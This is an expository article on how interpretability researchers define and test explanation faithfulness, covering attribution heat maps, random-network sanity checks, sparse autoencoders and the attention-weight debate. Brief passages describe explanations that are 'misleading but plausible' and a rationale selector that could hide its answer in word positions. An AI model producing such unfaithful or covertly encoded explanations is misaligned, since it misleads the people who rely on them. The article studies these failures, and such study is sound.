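# How interpretability researchers have argued over what makes an explanation faithful

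## What faithful, plausible and sufficient mean

Interpretability researchers study how trained AI models produce their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in the calculation, called weights, so nobody writes down a rule for, say, telling a good film review from a bad one. An explanation of such a model is a shorter account of why it produced a particular output, in terms a person can follow.

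Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model produced its output, and plausible when people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Researchers have argued since about 2018 over how to test for faithfulness. The answer affects whether explanations can support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

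### What an explanation looks like

Suppose a model that labels film reviews is given an example from Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*: "This movie is great. I love it." The model answers "positive". One way to explain the answer is to score every word by how much it contributed, with "great" and "love" presumably near the top. These scores are called an attribution, and for an image they form a heat map over the pixels. Another way is to pick out a few words, without scores, as the reason for the answer. This subset is usually called a rationale, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight" because "rationale" implies a human intention behind the selection, which may not fit the model.

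Other explanations describe the inside of the network. A network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each position in the input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit, made up of two connected components, in a two-layer language model that has to continue the sequence A B C A B. One component adds information about each symbol to the position after it, so the position holding C also holds information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, the other component uses that information to find C, the correct next symbol.

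An explanation can also be prose. A language model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers also use language models to describe a single activation in words. Prose explanations may contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about the model or its input.

### Lipton and Herman

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what the word meant. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that they shared no definition and that their claims had a "quasi-scientific character". Some papers meant transparency, the property that a person can understand how the model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a finished model but may not show how it works. Lipton's strictest form of transparency, "simulatability",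 required that a person could take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Even a linear model, a type known for being easy to understand, fails that test if it has enough inputs.

Lipton warned that post-hoc explanations can mislead. He described a system in which one model chose actions and a second, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, described the strategy. Nothing in that procedure requires the description to match whatever produced the action. More generally, a developer who optimises explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with "misleading but plausible" ones. Lipton compared this to institutions attributing admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

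Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, turned this worry into a distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. If the format is a decision tree at most ten levels deep, it is the ten-level tree that best reproduces the model's behaviour. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the audience's preferences or knowledge. (Herman is not quite consistent about simplicity, which counts as part of the format in one passage and as persuasion in another.)

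Herman criticized the practice of grading explanations by user studies. People trust an explanation more when it agrees with what they already expected, so if their expectations about the model are wrong, an explanation can score better by matching the error. Publication then compounds the bias, because methods that score well are published and other researchers copy them. Herman ran no experiment, so this remains a conjecture about incentives. Herman proposed first building the most accurate explanation available and scoring it against the model alone, then simplifying it and testing the result on people.

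### Faithfulness and human judgement

The current vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about natural-language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They credit the distinction to Herman, among others.

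Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case. An obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard. If the model relied on the defendant's race but the explanation listed previous convictions, nobody in the courtroom would have grounds to object. Lyu and colleagues cite studies of recidivism, college-admission and credit prediction in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

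Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how faithfulness and plausibility differ. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If one instead asked the audience how they would have decided and gave them their own reasons back as the explanation, they would find it perfectly plausible, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, a rule that many evaluations broke and still break. They argue that a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with the correct answers that human annotators supply, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and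 annotators' answers bring in ideas about what the model should have done.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that a plausibility test can give a correct explanation a score of zero. Wang and Wang used a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution is its weight multiplied by its brightness, so the true explanation is known. The test they examined, the Pointing Game, checks whether the pixel with the highest score falls inside a box drawn around the object. The true explanation scored 100 per cent. Wang and Wang then changed the weights so that the top left corner pixel contributed most, and by the same amount for every digit, which left all the classifications unchanged and accuracy at 79.51 per cent. The explanation was still exactly right, but its score fell to zero because the corner pixel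 was outside the box.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people do their jobs. They imagine a heat map that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though every map would give a false account of the model's reasoning.

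That argument doesn't rule out a narrower use of observers. Simulatability, in its now common sense, which differs from Lipton's, is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. It is scored by comparing the observer's predictions with the model's actual outputs, not by anyone's opinion of the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its whole account of faithfulness on this principle. The test is reasonable, though Lyu and colleagues point out two ways it can mislead. An explanation that merely contains the answer will help an observer guess the answer. And when human observers fail, the explanation may have been unfaithful, or they may not have understood it.

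### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Faithfulness needs a standard other than human approval. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of it in the literature, only a collection of tests, which they traced to three assumptions. They were prudent not to endorse these assumptions, because each has a serious counterexample.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A researcher who accepts it can judge an explanation method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But Lyu and colleagues reply that many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by quite different steps, so an accurate account of one would be wrong for another.

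The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So if a small change to the input leaves the output the same, the explanation should stay about the same too. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model could recognise one by the shape of the body and the other by the shape of the ears. If the explanation changes between the photographs, it may be unfaithful, or it may correctly reflect a model whose reasoning is unstable.

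The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Heat maps depend on it, since a single score per word cannot represent the effect of a combination of words. In language, words rarely contribute independently. In "not bad", for example, removing either word changes the other's contribution.

These counterexamples weaken the tests but don't make them worthless. On almost any view, a method is flawed if it gives the same explanation whatever the model has learned. But passing a test only rules out a particular objection, and doesn't prove that a method's explanations are faithful.

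### Removing, keeping and replacing

The most widely used tests change the input or the model and measure the effect on the output. Ablation does this by removing or overwriting part of either one. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues supplied formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which apply ablation to a rationale, the words selected as an explanation. A rationale is sufficient if its words alone reproduce the model's output. It is comprehensive if it includes all the important words, so that deleting them changes the output.

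A rationale can have either property without the other. In the film review, "great" alone may be enough for a positive answer, which would make it a sufficient rationale. But if "love" keeps the answer positive after "great" is deleted, the rationale is not comprehensive. In "not good", the word "not" may be comprehensive without being sufficient, because removing it may flip the answer but "not" alone doesn't determine the answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

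A review with half its words deleted is an off-distribution input, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's confidence drops, the cause may be that the deleted words mattered, or that the remaining text is broken English.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another input, instead of deleting it, to test whether the activation carries a given piece of information. A researcher might run the model on "This movie is great", insert an activation recorded while it processed "This movie is awful", and see whether the answer turns negative. Researchers who study circuits combine patching with ablation. Barez and colleagues report that these researchers often use "faithful" in a more specialised sense, for a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

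All of these tests need a control, a comparison case on which a sound explanation method should find nothing. An untrained network is one example. For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components and comparing the damage. Controls can also show that a test is bad. Wang and Wang masked image pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, and then in random order. The classifier's performance fell faster under the random order. By this test, random scores would be the better explanation, and Wang and Wang concluded that the test could not be trusted to rank explanations.

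### The missing record

Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly because there is no independent list of a model's reasons to check an explanation against. Anyone with access to a model can record every weight and activation, but the full record is unreadable, so an explanation has to compress it into reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions.

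When two methods give different explanations of the same output, there may be no neutral way to choose between them. Wang and Wang call this a vicious circle, because users would already have to know the model's mechanism to pick the right explanation of it. Statisticians call the underlying problem one of identifiability, which concerns whether the evidence and the stated criteria single out one explanation or leave several equally good.

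Researchers can avoid this difficulty in artificial settings by planting the reason themselves. In one design that Lyu and colleagues describe, the experimenters shuffle the labels on a set of reviews so that nothing in the text predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the rest. A model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so a faithful method should identify the articles as the reason for its predictions. Passing this test is reassuring, but it does not guarantee that the method will work on a model whose reasons nobody planted.

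### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used their tests to refute methods. One researcher would propose a method, and another would construct a counterexample and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to go on indefinitely, and they called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will always depart from what the model does on some inputs.

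Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness instead, on two scales. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task, such as judging film reviews, but not for another, such as answering questions. It might also be reliable only in some regions of the input space, so that a user could trust it on those inputs and ignore it elsewhere. This is sensible and matches how people treat other imperfect instruments. But grading requires a unit of measurement and a threshold for "enough", and they left both to later work.

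A few months later, Jacovi and Goldberg called the faithfulness requirement itself "vague and incomplete". Their follow-up paper examines systems in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those words. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could choose the answer itself and encode it in the position or number of the words it passes on. To test for such a signal, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the classifier recovered one system's decisions 69 per cent of the time and another's 54 per cent. They claimed only that the design allowed the predictors to use the signal, not that the predictors did so. An explanation could therefore meet the usual standard and still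 mislead a user who reads the selected words for their meaning.

Six years later, the definition of faithfulness is still loose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that most work either defines faithfulness informally or uses a particular test in place of a definition. The view that faithfulness is a matter of degree has spread, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to verbal descriptions of activations. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the concept itself is loose, because it is unclear from a rationale whether its words are meant to be enough for the prediction or only something the prediction depends on. Until someone decides which, there is no definite claim to test.

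## Heat maps on images and the random-network test

Researchers' first long debate about faithfulness concerned image classifiers, which they usually explained with heat maps. Between 2017 and 2023 they moved from judging the maps by eye to judging them by axioms, and then to comparing them with maps from untrained networks. Researchers still use the last test, now on language models.

### How a gradient heat map is computed

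An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives a score to each class, such as "junco", a small bird. A gradient heat map shows, for each pixel, how fast the score for a chosen class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If S(x) is the score for image x, the map is the list of partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, one per pixel. For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, and the map tends to be noisy.

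Researchers invented several ways to clean up gradient heat maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each step of the calculation from the score back to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse but smooth map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation to restore the detail.

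For some years, much of the argument for the cleaned-up maps was that they looked good. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) observed that guided backpropagation gives more attractive pictures than the plain gradient, but that there is no clear sense in which they are better.

### Judging maps by axioms

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) looked for a firmer standard. They considered altering the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether the class score fell, but the altered picture might be unlike those the network was trained on. (Other researchers later tried to avoid this problem by retraining the network on the altered pictures.) They also considered checking whether the highest-scoring pixels lay on the object, but a network may reasonably use context, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. They could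 not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model or from the side effects of altering the data, so they wrote down properties that any attribution should have. Attributions are defined relative to a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image.

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. For example, take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the feature x must get some credit.
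- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. A network that computes 2x gets the same scores as one that computes x + x.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. If a photograph scores 0.9 and the black image scores 0, the pixel scores add up to 0.9.
- Dummy, which they call Sensitivity(b): a feature that the function ignores gets zero, as with a corner pixel that never affects the output.
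- Linearity: if a third network's output is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. Averaging two networks averages their maps.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. In Sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0, x₁ and x₂ must score the same.

The plain gradient violates the sensitivity axiom because the function in the first example is flat at x = 2, which makes the gradient zero. Guided backpropagation violates it too. Sundararajan and colleagues instead proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the input minus the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output.

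Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only method that adds up gradients along a single path and also preserves symmetry. Another method, borrowed from the economics of cost-sharing, averages over several paths and also satisfies all the axioms, but it can give different results. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the cost-sharing method gives half to each. They admitted that preferring one answer seemed "somewhat subjective".

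A deeper limit of the axioms as accounts of faithfulness is that implementation invariance requires an attribution to ignore how the network arrives at its output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies this requirement on the grounds that an attribution that varied with the implementation might carry information about the architecture. The requirement is sensible for describing the function a network computes, but it rules out some of the information needed to describe the process by which the network computes it.

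### The tests of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. They ran it on photographs they had also given to a classifier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, although it uses no classifier and no training data. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map can easily take it for the network's reason for answering "bird".

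"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. In the parameter-randomisation test, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers and made the heat map again for the same image. One version randomised the layers in sequence, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. Another randomised only a single layer. In the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of them right. Such a network can only have memorised its training set, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

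Both tests check whether a map depends on what the network learned. If the map is the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't explain what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CT scans. If the explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it doesn't show how scans relate to diagnoses. A map that stays the same after randomisation may still reflect the network's architecture, because even an untrained image network processes its input in non-trivial ways, but it can't help find what has gone wrong in a particular trained model.

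They tried the first test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and on two smaller types of network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used the smaller networks for the second test. They compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity, including the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs.

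The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, however much of the network had its weights randomised. When the labels were shuffled, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

With integrated gradients, and with the simpler method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The correlation with the original maps stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The plain gradient passed the tests despite violating the sensitivity axiom, while integrated gradients, which was designed around the axioms, produced maps of a random network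 that an analyst could mistake for real explanations.

This happens because both methods multiply a gradient term by the image. In a picture of a digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying images by random vectors. They also analysed a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over the image. In that network, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are switched on. In a uniform patch of the image, these units are all in the same state, so only the edges stand out.

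### Signs, tasks and noise

Sundararajan and Taly defended integrated gradients the same year. According to Binder, Weber and colleagues' *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Sundararajan and Taly showed that the method passes the test that randomizes layers one after another if the attributions keep their signs. This agrees with the 2018 results, but it helps only users who look at the signs.

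Yona and Greenfeld objected more generally that the choice of task had confounded the results. Each picture in the handwritten-digit collection contains nothing but one digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and the trained network should respond to it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model. Photographs in ImageNet, which often have a single centred object, may raise the same problem.

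They therefore built three tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's. In the first, they deleted half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In the third, they put two photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on all three tasks. In the third, the trained network's map covered the espresso, while the random network's covered both photographs.

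This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. But on ordinary photographs, a user still could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld worried that once researchers choose the tasks carefully, the test becomes too easy to pass and no longer helps them choose between methods. They did not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model.

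Binder and colleagues objected to how researchers randomised the weights and measured the change in the maps. They started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method several of them had helped invent, scored badly under randomisation. Yet when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, those two methods were better at finding the patches that mattered to the classifier than the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

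They gave two explanations for this. First, the common similarity measure, SSIM, depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero for maps of independent random noise. A program that ignored the network and output random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Second, gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which would help them score well.

The second explanation is that the lower layers are still trained when the top ones are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so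 an accurate explanation should have changed little too.

They concluded that the test is a sound yes-or-no check for whether the weights affect the map, but that nobody should rank methods by how much their maps change. I accept that conclusion for partly random networks, where the argument about lower layers is strongest. It doesn't explain the original failure of guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even when every layer was randomized.

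The replies limit what the test shows but don't refute it. A failure counts against a method only if it recurs on other tasks and with other measures of similarity.

The random-network test became routine anyway. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier, randomising the layers step by step, and reports that the rank correlation between the heat maps before and after randomisation is low.

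### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

By then many researchers had moved from heat maps to the activations of language models, and the random-network test came into use there too. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a latent, corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as legal terminology.

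There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies with randomised weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

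On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the trained version scored better, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues (2023) on one-layer networks.

As with the outline of the bird, the structure probably comes from the input. Text is already sparse, since any given word appears rarely, and a random network preserves much of that sparsity. If an input x = Dz is a mixture of a few active features z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a mixture of the same few features. An autoencoder can recover them even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific words at every layer. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more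 abstract concepts. The standard scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claimed only that high average scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find any.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, came closest to a rebuttal. It reports slightly higher description scores for a trained model than for a random one, but it used a different scoring task, in which the language model picks out whole passages instead of marked words. On another of its measures, the random model scored higher. Changing the scoring task doesn't seem to settle the matter either, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high passage-type scores on a random GPT-2. The trained and random models did differ in repeatability in that study, since autoencoders trained from different random starting points did not find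 the same features in the random model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder but kept the language model trained. In their most successful version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, which leaves room for a substantial learned component. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to around 0.6. In a separate experiment with 3,200 planted features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict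 on autoencoders.

At least one method passes the random-network test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's individual dimensions, without an autoencoder. On Qwen 3.5-4B, its average score was 0.801 after training and 0.608 with random weights, and none of the 175 concepts reached its threshold in the random version.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some succeeded by chance. The paper lists similar false discoveries from applying heat maps, autoencoders, circuits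 and other methods to random networks.

Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states in advance which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions, and the researcher reports how uncertain that choice is. The researcher also runs the same method on B random networks. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Twenty random networks are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained one.

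The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The fair measure of what training added is therefore the gap between the trained and random networks. In a third experiment, on the geographical coordinates of place names, the later layers of a trained Pythia model clearly beat the random versions.

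*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar, because a real mechanism can still have several incompatible explanations. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits can't decide between them, but an intervention can. If a researcher forces A to 1, the real network always outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still outputs X. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under every intervention on A and B. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

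The proposal also lets researchers choose questions that favour the explanation they already prefer, although they must disclose the choice. They can choose the comparison network too. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares each trained network with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. It rejects the common alternative of shuffling the data, because the quantities it looks for vary smoothly across space and shuffling destroys all smoothness. Every smooth quantity passed the shuffling test easily, whether or not it came from training.

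## Attention weights as explanations

In 2019 several groups of researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a text classifier's answers. Many text classifiers gave each word an attention weight while computing an answer. Explaining these models had seemed easier than explaining image models, where researchers were arguing about heat maps, because the weights already provided a score for every word and nobody had to invent a method for extracting one.

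### How attention works in a text classifier

Most of the models in the dispute were small. An encoder, usually a BiLSTM, turns each word of the text into a vector. A BiLSTM is a network that processes the text forwards and backwards, carrying information from word to word. The attention layer then gives each vector a score. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The model multiplies each vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to a final layer, which gives the answer.

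Suppose the three words in the review "a wonderful film" have scores of 0, 2 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. For simplicity, suppose also that the final layer uses only one number from each word's vector, which is 0 for "a", 3 for "wonderful" and 1 for "film". The weighted sum is about 2.25, which the final layer converts into a 90 per cent probability that the review is positive. A heat map of the weights would rightly mark "wonderful" most strongly. If all the weight went to "a" instead, the sum would be 0 and the probability would fall to 50 per cent.

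If the encoder has spread the information about "wonderful" over the whole phrase, the three numbers might be 2.2, 2.3 and 2.2. The heat map would look the same as before, but any set of weights would now give a sum between 2.2 and 2.3 and a probability of 90 or 91 per cent. In a similar example from Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), the vector for "movie" comes 80 per cent from "movie" and 20 per cent from "the" and "good", so a high weight on that vector doesn't mean that the word "movie" mattered.

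Attention had a good reputation as an explanation. Its inventors used it for machine translation, where the weights often matched words with their translations. Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

### "Attention is not Explanation"

Jain and Wallace (2019), one of whom had previously presented attention as a source of interpretability, quoted that remark in *Attention is not Explanation* and tested it. They reasoned that if the weights were faithful, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained models on eight classification datasets and two for question answering. The texts ranged from tweets and single sentences to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words, from which a model predicted, for instance, whether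 the patient had diabetes.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With a BiLSTM encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on long film reviews, as low as 0.08 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, and no higher than 0.47 on any dataset. With a simple encoder that processed each word separately, it was at least 0.65 on all seven two-way classification tasks. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low agreement, because each vector it produces may contain information from every word, while the heat map assigns that vector's attention weight to a single word.

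"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledged that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose ranking by importance is mostly noise and lowers Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement between rankings. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and the effect of leaving words out, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

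Jain and Wallace then kept the trained model's vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. When they shuffled the weights at random, the output often barely changed, even if the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search got close to that maximum.

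In one unfavourable film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model gave a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same score. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible, so showing a reader the original heat map was misleading. The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had detected diabetes, moving the weights did change its answer, probably because that answer depended on a few words in the summary.

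### Setting the largest weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the encoder and asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the model's decision. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

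Serrano and Smith found that removing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as it should if weights reflect importance. But in the models that weighted whole sentences, 84 to 90 per cent of the documents kept their label whichever weight they removed. They thought this was partly because documents contain repeated information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

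They therefore removed items one at a time from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. The test favors the gradient, which measures how the decision responds to small changes in the same weights that the test sets to zero. But people also take attention heat maps to show how the decision responds to those weights.

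In models without an encoder, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for simple encoders. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing, but objected to the swapped weights because no model had produced them. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, so the weights a model computes depend on the vectors and on how the final layer uses them. Jain and Wallace removed that dependence and chose new weights for each text separately. The long film reviews in their data average 179 words, so the search had about 179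 weights to adjust per review and only one output to preserve, and its success was unsurprising.

They also argued that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They wrote that researchers use attention scores as "an explanation; not the explanation". The final layer may be able to reach the same answer from many weightings, but the trained model computed a particular one.

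Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the two-way classification tasks. They first fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the model, to see whether the model needed attention. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (which ranges from 0 to 1) hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One was the baseball and hockey collection, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. The diabetes model did need attention, since its score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

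They next trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film reviews. They varied a lot on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that a search could find very different weights there.

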